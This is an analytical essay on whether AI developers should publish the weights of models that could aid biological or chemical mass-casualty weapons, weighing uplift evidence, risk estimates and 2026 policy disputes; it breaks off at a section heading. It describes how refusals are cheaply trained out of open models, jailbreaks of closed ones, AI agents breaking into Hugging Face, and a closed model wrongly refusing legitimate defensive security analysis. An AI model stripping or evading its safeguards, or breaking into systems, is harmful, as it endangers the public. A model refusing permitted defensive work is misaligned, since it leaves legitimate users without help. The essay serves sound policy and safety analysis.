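# Open release of AI models that could help build mass-casualty weapons: the case for lasting developer duties, and the case against

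## What the dispute is about

A trained AI language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. The biggest models have trillions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its task well, so everything the model has learned, from French grammar to organic chemistry, is stored in them. Some companies that train models keep the file to themselves. Others publish it, and anyone can then download the model, run it and alter it.

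The dispute is about whether developers should publish AI models that are good enough at biology or chemistry to help someone build a mass-casualty weapon, and whether they still owe the public anything after publishing one. A mass-casualty weapon is a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon able to kill many people in one attack. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, AI companies and government testing institutes now treat an AI-enabled biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. They disagree with much of the software industry about what this means for open release.

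### Open and closed weights

A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a partner controls, so users can send it text and get text back but never hold the weights. Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, is a closed model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, who compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it.

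Open-weight is a narrower term than open source. The developer of an open-weight model usually keeps its training data private and may attach conditions to the use of the weights. For example, the licence for Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, requires any company whose business is hosting models to sign a separate agreement with the developer before any commercial use, once the company's revenue passes $20 million in twelve months (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Such a licence gives the developer some control over firms it can find and sue, but none over a person who downloads the weights in secret.

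Publication costs the developer three powers that it has over a closed model.

A company that finds a flaw in a closed model can correct it, or switch the model off, for everybody at once. It cannot recall published weights in this way, because they sit on machines it does not own. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, pointed out that people can also adapt and rename a downloaded model and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin, which makes even finding the copies hard.

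Another is monitoring. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". CBS News explains that the company could do this partly because every conversation with Claude runs through a system it oversees. A developer has no such record when someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

The developer also loses the power to enforce safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model giving dangerous help. One such measure is a filter, a separate program that reads questions and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It runs on the company's servers and is not part of the weights, so releasing the weights does not release the filter. The company can also train the model itself to refuse. That refusal is built into the weights, but anyone who holds them can remove it with further training. Steph Guerra, who leads research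 on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, says her team tested several open-weight models and found removing their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost". Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA, which both favour open weights, concede in a joint paper that the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights, as Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports.

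The difference between closed and open models is real but not absolute. Users of closed models find jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get past the safeguards, and a thief who copied a closed model's weights would have everything that open release gives away. Many users of open-weight models reach them through a hosting company instead of downloading the weights. Kimi K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can run, and Willison counted seven providers on one marketplace already offering access to it when the weights came out. A host can filter and monitor use if it chooses, but no one has to go through a host, and the people most worth monitoring have the most reason to avoid one.

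### Uplift and the steps to an attack

Uplift is how much better a person performs a weapons-relevant task when an AI model is added to the resources they already had. A model that recites a page of a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Anthropic applied the same idea in the safeguards it adopted in 2025, which target help that is "additive to what is already possible without large language models". The safeguards are meant to stop a model from guiding someone through a long chain of weapons work, not to hide single facts that anyone can look up.

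Researchers measure uplift in trials that compare people who have a model with people who do not. High uplift in such a trial would not show how much harm publishing the model does, since the same person might have got the same help from a closed model or from an open one already in circulation. Marginal risk is the risk that an open release adds beyond those alternatives.

How much uplift matters depends on where in the work it comes. Between the intention to attack and the attack lie roughly five steps, here set out for a biological weapon:

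1. Planning. The attacker settles on an aim and a way of reaching it. This is informational work, a matter of reading and reasoning.
2. Acquiring materials. The attacker has to obtain the biological material and the equipment. This is mainly physical, and it brings the attacker into contact with suppliers who may ask questions. Knowing what to obtain is informational.
3. Production. Designing the agent is informational. Building and testing it are physical, and they take place in a wet lab, that is, a laboratory for hands-on biological or chemical work. They also call on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by doing and find hard to put into words.
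4. Weaponisation. The attacker turns the product into something that can harm many people. This step is largely physical, with technical knowledge behind it.
5. Release. The attacker carries out the attack, which is a physical act.

Guerra, in her interview with RAND, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on this pathway, which has technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout. That is a strong reason not to treat every dangerous answer as a weapon in the making, but the line between informational and physical work is not fixed. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* lists troubleshooting among the things that AI may make easier, along with planning and pulling together technical literature. Advice about what went wrong may or may not fix a failed experiment, and whether it can replace years of laboratory experience is one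 of the main points in dispute. The same article states that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological-weapons project on its own, bought materials for one or released a pathogen. Guerra concedes that nobody can easily test the risk from end to end, so researchers rely on what she calls snapshots of single steps.

### Two senses of a lasting duty

A lasting duty is an obligation that a developer keeps after releasing a model openly. The phrase can mean two things, and people who agree on one may well disagree on the other.

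In one sense, a duty lasts if no open-source exemption waives it. Lawmakers often exempt open models from some of the rules that bind closed ones, as the European Union does in parts of its AI Act, to avoid burdening researchers and volunteers. A duty without such an exemption applies to open and closed models alike, but the developer may fulfil it completely before publishing anything. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic proposed mandatory pre-release testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment is the question of whether a model behaves as its makers intended).

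In the other sense, a duty lasts because it continues after the weights are public. Incident reporting could work this way. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a plan from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that calls for mandatory reporting of AI incidents. Their summary does not single out open-weight models, but a developer that learned of a dangerous use of its published model could comply, since it would only have to report what it knows. It could not comply with a duty to withdraw the model or to monitor everyone who uses it, because it gave up those powers when it released the weights. Duties that continue after release therefore have to fit what a developer can still do.

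### How the dispute reached its present form

The warnings became prominent in 2023. That July, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI systems might supply what most people lack to carry out a large biological attack. In the same month Meta published the weights of Llama 2, then one of the strongest open models. By October a group of researchers that included the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt had compared Llama 2 with a version whose refusals they had removed, and argued that publishing the weights of future, more capable models would spread access to pandemic agents.

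At that point the danger was a forecast. Anthropic already trained the models it sold to refuse dangerous requests about mass-casualty weapons, and in May 2025 it added stronger safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's internal policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must take extra precautions. The company had not established that the model had reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records this as the first deployment under the AI Safety Level 3 standard. The measures included filters that read conversations as they happen, a search for new jailbreaks and, by Anthropic's account, more than 100 security controls, many of them meant to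 stop anyone copying the weights. Nearly all of these measures depend on the developer keeping the weights private, because a developer that publishes them cannot update filters on other people's computers and can no longer prevent copying.

Open models kept improving, and the dispute intensified in July 2026. On July 16, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to publish the weights by July 27, according to hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026). Moonshot ranked K3 below the best Anthropic and OpenAI models overall but above them on some tasks. K3 was also much cheaper than those models.

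The US government reacted within days. In 2025, officials had considered measures against Chinese open models, including putting them on the Entity List (a trade blacklist that would have cut off US access without a licence) and an order making US companies that host such models liable for security breaches. Colleagues wary of regulation had stopped all of these, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), and K3 revived them. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, attacked large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. White House officials claimed that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's most powerful model this way, and the Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions. The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reports that 179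 startups wrote to the administration on the same day to argue against a ban.

On 24 July a coalition led by Microsoft and NVIDIA published a letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, but Anthropic did not. On 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and wanted testing instead. The next day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,324 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. Their statement has little to do with open weights as such, but Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, groups it with the other two as part of the same few weeks of argument.

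Weapons played a smaller part in the dispute than one might expect. The industry letter admits that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and discusses cyberattacks, but does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Amodei raised biological attacks as his secondary concern, after the military use of AI by authoritarian states. Much of the dispute was about prices, market share and intellectual property, and both camps had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and NVIDIA sells chips to whoever runs open ones. A former Commerce Department official called it a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry", according to a New York Times account summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

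The administration backed off, at least for now. Its August 2026 AI framework invites companies to voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The text says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework therefore creates no lasting duty in either sense. In November, officials were discussing whether to make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had still taken no restrictive or punitive action against the Chinese developers, Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports.

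### Three positions

Some people argue that a developer should withhold the weights of any model that might seriously help someone build a mass-casualty weapon, because nobody can take them back once they are published. They say such a model should run only on servers where the developer can monitor its use, refuse requests and shut it off.

Others would let developers publish freely, arguing that open models spread the benefits of AI, help defenders and give attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. They would protect the public with defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as screening synthetic DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early and mounting a fast medical response.

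A third camp would let developers openly release a capable model once it had passed tests of what it can do with its safeguards removed. Developers would still have some obligations after the weights were public, such as reporting incidents.

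## The case for withholding dangerous models

The argument for withholding weights covers only models that cross some line of ability. People who make it generally accept open release below that line. It runs like this:

1. The model would give real uplift to people who want to build a mass-casualty weapon and cannot do so now.
2. Once the developer has published the weights, nobody can take them back.
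3. Safeguards inside the weights will not hold.
4. The possible harm is very large. One attack might kill hundreds of thousands of people, or millions.
5. Nobody should take an irreversible step that exposes other people to a serious risk of that kind, unless the benefits clearly outweigh it and there is no safer way to get them.
6. The decisive duty therefore falls before release. The developer must find out what the model can do, and keep the weights private if the answer is bad enough.

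The claims about uplift, irreversibility, safeguards and harm are empirical. Hardly anyone disputes that release is irreversible. Tests can partly show whether a model gives uplift and whether its safeguards survive, and the answers may differ between models. The size of the harm is harder to estimate because no terrorist has carried out a biological attack on this scale.

The fifth step is a moral claim, so people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about it. Someone might hold that only the attacker is responsible for an attack, or that a technology useful to millions is worth some deaths, as most societies decided about cars. The words "no safer way" also matter, because a closed model gives many users most of what they wanted from an open one. If the weights are withheld, those users lose only what open weights alone provide, such as privacy, the freedom to alter the model and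 independence from its developer.

### From Llama 2 to Kimi K3

An early detailed version of the argument rests on the Llama 2 comparison of October 2023. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues ran the comparison at MIT and describe it in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023). Seventeen people, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, played bioterrorists who openly stated their aims. They asked both versions of the model how to obtain the influenza virus behind the 1918 pandemic. The researchers chose that virus because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, and they estimated a 95% chance, approximately, that it would fail to spread today.

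One version was Meta's own, which almost always refused. The other was a copy that outside developers had trained to answer anything, and it nearly always tried to help. That training cost about $200, compared with the estimated $5 million Meta had spent on training the original. Meta's version, given blunt requests, was meant to represent a future model with near-perfect safeguards, and the altered copy was meant to represent the same model after someone had removed them. No participant gathered everything needed in the one to three hours available, though one came very close. The researchers concluded that their warning about future open models held "no matter how robustly safeguarded" those models were.

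The exercise is good evidence that safeguards in the open models of 2023 did not hold, but it is weak evidence of uplift. All the participants could also search the web, and no comparison group used the web alone, so we can't tell how much they would have learned without a model. Gopal and colleagues replied that they never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere, only that a model makes it much easier to find and judge. They also conceded that open release of the models of the time arguably did not yet do more harm than good.

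They proposed making a developer liable if it published a model's weights, or failed to stop a thief from copying them, and the model then contributed to a catastrophe above a set size, whoever carried it out. They borrowed the idea from nuclear power, where the owner of a plant pays for an accident regardless of fault. Developers would have to carry insurance, and premiums would rise with the model's ability in biology. A developer could still legally publish a dangerous model if it found an insurer willing to cover it, but the hope was that none would.

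*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says more bluntly that releasing the weights of a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction "would be irresponsible". It also points out that the results of tests before release may not stay valid, because outsiders can improve a model after publication, sometimes well beyond what the developer saw in testing.

Amodei's statement for Anthropic of 27 July 2026 is milder than the argument set out above. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and argues that banning US businesses from using Chinese open models would not affect the people he worries about, because they are unlikely to be running legitimate American companies. He instead wants mandatory tests, which would exempt weaker models such as those from startups and universities. Whether open models add risk, and whether developers can reduce it, should "emerge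 from testing, rather than be decided in advance", he says, citing research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer. He accepts that release is irreversible, but would judge uplift and safeguards separately for each model.

Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails a compulsory test. But the test would achieve little if failing had no consequences, and the obvious consequence for a model that gives serious help with a biological weapon is that its weights stay private. Read this way, his position supports withholding the weights in the worst cases and releasing them openly in most others. He adds that testing would have to be global to work, including in China, and thinks China might agree because it has its own reasons to fear an AI-designed biological weapon.

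### Putting a number on the harm

How bad is the risk? A common way to estimate it is to multiply along a chain:

expected deaths per year = number of people who could try × chance that each tries in a given year × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths if it succeeds

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, treated an attack as a chain of steps, each of which can fail, to ask whether many poorly equipped people or a few powerful ones pose the greater biological danger. The answer depends heavily on the number of steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a well-funded group has a 95% chance of completing each step and an amateur has a 50% chance. Over five steps, the group succeeds 77% of the time and the amateur 3%. With two steps, the figures are 90% and 25%. If there are ten amateurs for every such group, a successful attack is more likely to come from the group when there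 are five steps, but from an amateur when there are two. The paper's abstract reports that powerful actors are the more likely source of an attack, but that weaker ones can quickly overtake them as the number of necessary steps falls. A model that gets a beginner safely through several steps has much the same effect as removing those steps.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) put numbers into such a chain for one scenario in which a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He counted about 150,000 people in the world with doctorates in laboratory biology and about 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. He then assumed that AI raised from 1% to 11% the share of the graduates who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and that it could also help them plan an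 attack.

His inputs imply 0.006 attempts a year among the graduates without the AI (20 million people × 1% who could do it × 0.03 in a million who would try). With the AI, 11% could do it and 0.06 in a million would try, which gives 0.13 attempts a year, about 22 times as many. Among the biologists, who needed less help to begin with, attempts only double, from 0.009 to 0.018 a year. Most of the added danger therefore comes from people who could not have managed without help. None of these figures allows for attackers whom the authorities stop.

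After adding other groups and assuming that about one attack in five would cause an epidemic, Righetti estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The higher death estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, gave a lower central estimate of 8,000.

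Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, objects that one step is so much harder than the rest that poorly equipped attackers cannot complete it. An agent capable of global catastrophe has to be new to its victims and spread among them, and he argues that nobody can tell from its design whether it will spread. Finding out takes slow, expensive testing under real conditions, which better AI does not shorten. If he is right, a lone attacker who gets help with the other steps still could not cause a global catastrophe. His argument applies less to an epidemic of a known disease. Health authorities would recognise and understand the disease, but it could still kill many people before they contained it.

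A second method is to ask experts for the final probability directly, without working through the chain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about fixing failed experiments.

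The smallest toll that counts in the survey is 100,000 deaths, so the rise of 1.2 percentage points implies at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year (1.2% of 100,000). If an epidemic that takes off kills about 2.5 million people, as in Righetti's chain, the same rise implies about 30,000.

None of this is yet the cost of open release, because the question was about AI in general. Some of the added risk would come from closed models that attackers had tricked into helping, or from stolen ones. The cost of openness depends on the share that would disappear if developers kept the weights of dangerous models private:

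| Share of the added risk due to open models | Extra expected deaths a year at 100,000 per epidemic | At 2.5 million per epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 600 | 15,000 |
| 100% | 1,200 | 30,000 |

Nobody has measured that share. Righetti equates 12,000 expected deaths with about $100 billion. At that rate, the middle row comes to $5 billion a year in one column and $125 billion in the other. Open models might well be worth more than $5 billion a year to the world, so the minimum figure is not enough to justify withholding them, though $125 billion a year would be much harder to outweigh.

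The survey also covered safeguards. When the specialists assumed that AI let half of all non-experts synthesise influenza, their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that frontier models had to keep their weights closed and resist jailbreaks, and that the law required manufacturers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The difference is at least 850 expected deaths a year. People who favour withholding can fairly cite this reduction as evidence for the safeguards combined, but it does not show how much closed weights contribute, since synthesis screening would work just as well against someone using an open model.

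There is also reason to doubt the 1.5%. OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025, though most participants had not expected this until after 2030. If the specialists had been right about what such a result meant, later forecasts should have been close to 1.5%, but they were not. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a second survey by the institute, begun after August 2025, with 77 forecasters and specialists. Their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the event was broader and included accidents and outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Among those who answered a second time, after learning that a laboratory trial had found no significant help to novices from AI, the median fell to 0.2%. It rose to 0.7% when they assumed a future trial would find that AI made novices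 five times as likely to succeed. The two surveys had different panels, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that forecasters worry less about a good score on a virology test once it has happened. Forecasts also varied widely. In the first round of the second survey, a quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more.

Some people accept a high estimate of the harm and still decline to campaign against open release, because they worry more about humanity losing control of far more powerful AI. One such estimate, from 2025, is that open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. At $1 million to $10 million a life, that loss is worth $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, probably more than the ordinary benefits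 of open weights. But open weights also let researchers outside the big companies study how models work and let the public see what AI can do. The same analysis puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and related causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion people. If a year of open release reduced those expected deaths by even one part in 16,000, it would prevent as many deaths as it caused.

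That makes the answer depend almost entirely on how much safety research gains from open weights, and there are reasons to doubt that it gains much. Outside researchers have mostly used small open models, which are unlikely to be the first to help with weapons. Closed developers could also give researchers deeper access without releasing the weights. Even people who find the calculation persuasive tend not to campaign for release, because the deaths are more likely than the benefit. They also expect to change their minds about open weights once models can substantially speed up AI research or help design new biological weapons.

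### Why one developer can decide for everyone

Withholding works only if everyone who can build the model withholds it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes this problem in general terms. When several people can each take a step that affects all of them, and each acts on an honest judgement of the common good, the step is taken more often than it should be, because only one of them has to misjudge it.

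Suppose ten developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, compared with 5% for a single developer. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the effect to an auction, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the developer that publishes will often be the one that most underestimated the danger. Commercial motives make this worse, because the calculation assumes that every developer means well.

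Withholding a harmless model by mistake does less lasting damage than releasing a dangerous one. The developer can publish the harmless model the next year, and a competitor can publish a similar one.

The published version of the paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), proposes that people in this position should hold back from acting alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* answers that acting without general consent has often been a good thing, and quotes the original authors' admission that history does not clearly support their principle. That is a fair objection to a general rule, since much science and dissent began with someone who did not wait for permission. The objection is less convincing for a step that nobody can undo and that could, at worst, cause an epidemic.

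Voluntary restraint in AI can fail when a single developer decides to publish. Anthropic kept its weights private throughout, but Moonshot still published Kimi K3. People who take the curse seriously therefore tend to want rules that bind every capable developer, and Amodei says tests would have to be global for the same reason.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models what one developer's restraint achieves if others may publish anyway. In the model, each group eventually finds a substitute for the withheld system, by theft, by building its own or by using a rival's release. In the paper's illustrative figures, well-resourced attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders about 1.43. After two years, about 85% of those attackers and 75% of the defenders would have one. If the withheld system was equally useful to both groups, publishing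 it at the start would by then have added more to what defenders could do than to what well-resourced attackers could do.

Opportunists, by contrast, have almost no other route to the capability, so publication gives them nearly all of it. For biological weapons, this matters more than the delay to states or organised groups, because the case for withholding is mostly about people who could not otherwise succeed. Commey also counts the inability to recall the weights as a separate drawback of publishing. But once another developer has released an equally capable open model, opportunists have a substitute too, and continued withholding by everyone else protects very little. The case is therefore strongest for the first developer to reach a dangerous level of ability, and it weakens each time someone else publishes a comparable model.

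### Tiny probabilities and commercial motives

Critics say this kind of reasoning can justify anything, because a large enough catastrophe multiplied by any probability above zero will outweigh every ordinary benefit. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward that you cannot quite rule out.

The objection is strong when the feared outcome is human extinction. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* includes an estimate based on the historical pattern of terrorist attacks, in which an attack ten times as deadly is about a third as likely. The estimate extends that pattern to five billion deaths, far beyond any attack that has happened. Assuming one biological attack a year and a one-in-ten chance that an attack of that size ends in extinction, it puts the risk at between one and two in a million each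 year. Expert judgement is not much more reliable. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median biorisk expert in one forecasting exercise put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at 1%, while the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.01%. These figures differ by a factor of 100, so a policy that depends on which one is right has a weak basis.

The case for withholding does not depend on a risk of extinction, though. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is well within human experience, and a yearly chance of 0.3% or 1.5% is far from negligible. Governments regulate dams and chemical plants to prevent less likely accidents. The objection also applies to the takeover argument for open release, where a reduction of one part in 16,000 was enough to justify 100,000 deaths a year. The sensible response is to demand better evidence for the probabilities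 on both sides, and to be most suspicious of whichever conclusion depends on the smallest probability.

Critics object that closed developers gain commercially from withholding. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports their charge that Anthropic talks down open models to protect its business from cheaper rivals. It adds that OpenAI is said to be lobbying against open weights even though it signed the industry letter in their favour. Amodei replies that he opposes a ban on Chinese models, though he agrees it would protect US companies from competition. The Decoder also notes that his warnings about Anthropic's own models helped prompt a US ban, so he has not warned only about competitors.

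A closed developer has the best access to the most capable models and a financial interest in finding them too dangerous to release openly. That interest does not make the finding false. Gopal and colleagues had no closed model to sell, and they described themselves as makers of open-source software who regretted what they had found. Still, neither closed developers nor those that publish their weights, who have the opposite interest, should be the only judge of whether a model gives real uplift. This is a good reason for the independent risk evaluation that *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends before any release of a model suspected of dangerous abilities.

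## The case for open release

Supporters of open release make four main claims: that a new open model adds little to what an attacker already has, that openness helps people defend against attacks, that leaving powerful AI to a few companies is dangerous in itself, and that one developer's restraint achieves little when another will publish. They seldom claim that nobody could misuse a published model. Any of the four claims can be true while the others are false. For example, concentrated power could be dangerous enough to justify open release even if release helps some terrorists, a trade-off that doesn't arise if a new model adds nothing to an attacker's abilities.

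### What a release adds

In December 2023, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues called marginal risk the critical question about open models in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, and found little evidence on it. Two months later, many of the same researchers published a six-step method for assessing it, adapted from computer security, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The method can be applied, for example, to a science graduate with no laboratory experience who wants to start an epidemic with a known virus and has an open model with its refusals removed.

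1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the attacker, his resources and the way he would use the model. This one works alone on a small budget and wants help with planning and with failed experiments.
2. Estimate the existing risk. How likely is he to succeed without any open model? Righetti, for instance, assumed that 1% of such graduates could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza without AI.
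3. Examine the existing defences. A DNA manufacturer may refuse the graduate's order, and health authorities may contain the outbreak.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Researchers compare people who have the new model with people who have the web, a closed model or an older open one.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk. Wider synthesis screening might stop him however good his advice was.
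6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. One assumption might be that no model can replace laboratory experience, which a later model could prove wrong.

The fourth step matters most, as some invented figures show. Suppose the graduate's chance of success is 1% with the web alone, 2.5% with the best open model already available, and 3% with a new one. The new model raises his chance by two percentage points over the web alone, but publishing it adds only half a point, because he would otherwise have used the older model.

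Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven published studies of misuse and found that only one, a study of AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, covered them all. The Llama 2 exercise by Gopal and colleagues identified its threat clearly and partly covered existing defences, but it missed the other four steps. It did not compare the model with the web, and it gave no evidence that closed models would have stopped the same people. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study may still be right. The method does not always favour openness. When they applied it to sexual images of real people made without consent, they found that open models added considerable risk and that good defences were hard to find.

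If the argument is sound, it shows only that publishing a particular model now would do little extra harm. Open release could still be unsafe in general, because each release raises the baseline against which the next is judged. If ten releases each add half a percentage point to the graduate's chances, together they add five points, even though each looked almost harmless compared with the one before.

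A study that fails to show marginal risk has not shown that the risk is low, so it matters a great deal who has to produce the evidence. It was reasonable to ask critics for it when the models were the weak ones of 2023, but the developer should have to produce it for a model that might be near a dangerous threshold, because publication is irreversible and the developer is best placed to run the tests.

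Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained the model further to make it as capable as possible at biology, then compared it with other open and closed models. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that this version of gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" threshold for biological risk. That is better evidence than most developers have offered, but o3 had matched expert virologists at fixing failed experiments, and OpenAI could monitor the people who used it. A slightly weaker model whose users nobody can monitor might still be more useful to an attacker.

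Low marginal risk would also weaken the case for some lasting duties. Kapoor and colleagues argue that developers of open models would find it difficult or impossible to take responsibility for what other people do with the weights. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that liability and licensing would burden these developers disproportionately. Gopal and colleagues wanted that burden to fall on developers of dangerous models, because they hoped no insurer would cover such a model. Whether the extra burden is unfair therefore depends on whether the model adds risk.

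### The sceptics' evidence in 2024 and since

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the published evidence that AI could help with biological weapons. For chatbots they found four studies:

| Study | Participants | Compared with the web alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 9 to 12 students | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people of varied expertise | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
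| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 undergraduates | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Not stated | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

They concluded that the chatbots of the time did not meaningfully raise the risk of an attack compared with the internet. They also pointed out that no study had linked better information to success in the later, physical steps. They were hardly more worried about specialised AI tools for biology, such as programs that predict protein shapes. These tools made mistakes, lacked data and needed skilled users, so the danger came mainly from states and other sophisticated groups.

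This was a fair reading of limited evidence. The studies were small, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had helped with three of the four. Peppin and colleagues themselves wrote that it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility that AI could increase the risk, and called for research on the whole chain from idea to attack.

Since then, the claim that a chatbot offers no more than a search engine has become much harder to defend. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published in February 2026, Jasper Götting of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio describes a "stark qualitative difference" between getting a complete answer to a question and hunting for the pieces yourself, probably without success. Models' scores on written troubleshooting tests are also evidence against the claim, but the laboratory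 trial found no significant help to novices. So far, the evidence gives more support to the sceptics' doubts about whether models help with physical work than to their doubts about the information models provide.

### Helping the defenders

The best-known statement of the argument that open release helps defenders is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter of 24 July 2026. Microsoft was one of the 25 original signatories, and by 3 August it counted more than 270. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the original developer loses control of them and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they oppose a ban. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that flaws are found faster when many outsiders can examine a model. They add that a closed model can fail in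 ways outsiders cannot detect.

Their example of defence is cybersecurity, where the argument has real support. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Hugging Face asked Anthropic's closed models to help investigate, but they mistook its analysis of the attack for an attack and refused. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. Some volunteers who maintain widely used software also lack special access to closed models because they are outside the developers' programmes for security work, so they miss bugs that better-equipped attackers might find.

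Open weights have also helped safety research. Kapoor and colleagues cite researchers who used open models to show how little training it takes to undo a model's refusals, and to find attacks that also worked on closed models. But researchers can do much of this work with models too weak to help build a weapon, so it supports open weights in general more than it supports releasing a dangerous model.

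The cybersecurity example doesn't carry over easily to biology. A programmer who finds a software flaw can often write a fix within days and send it to every user, but nobody can fix human immune systems that way. Amodei, replying for Anthropic, worries that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He compares that defence to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. He may be wrong about how fast an attacker could work, and judging whether biological defence can keep pace requires separate evidence. But defenders don't necessarily gain more from a model than attackers do, and the signatories offer no biological evidence that they would.

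They also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That is sensible for fraud or ordinary hacking, because society can see the harm, learn from it and tighten the rules. But the first demonstrated harm from a mass-casualty weapon might be a successful attack.

### Power in a few hands

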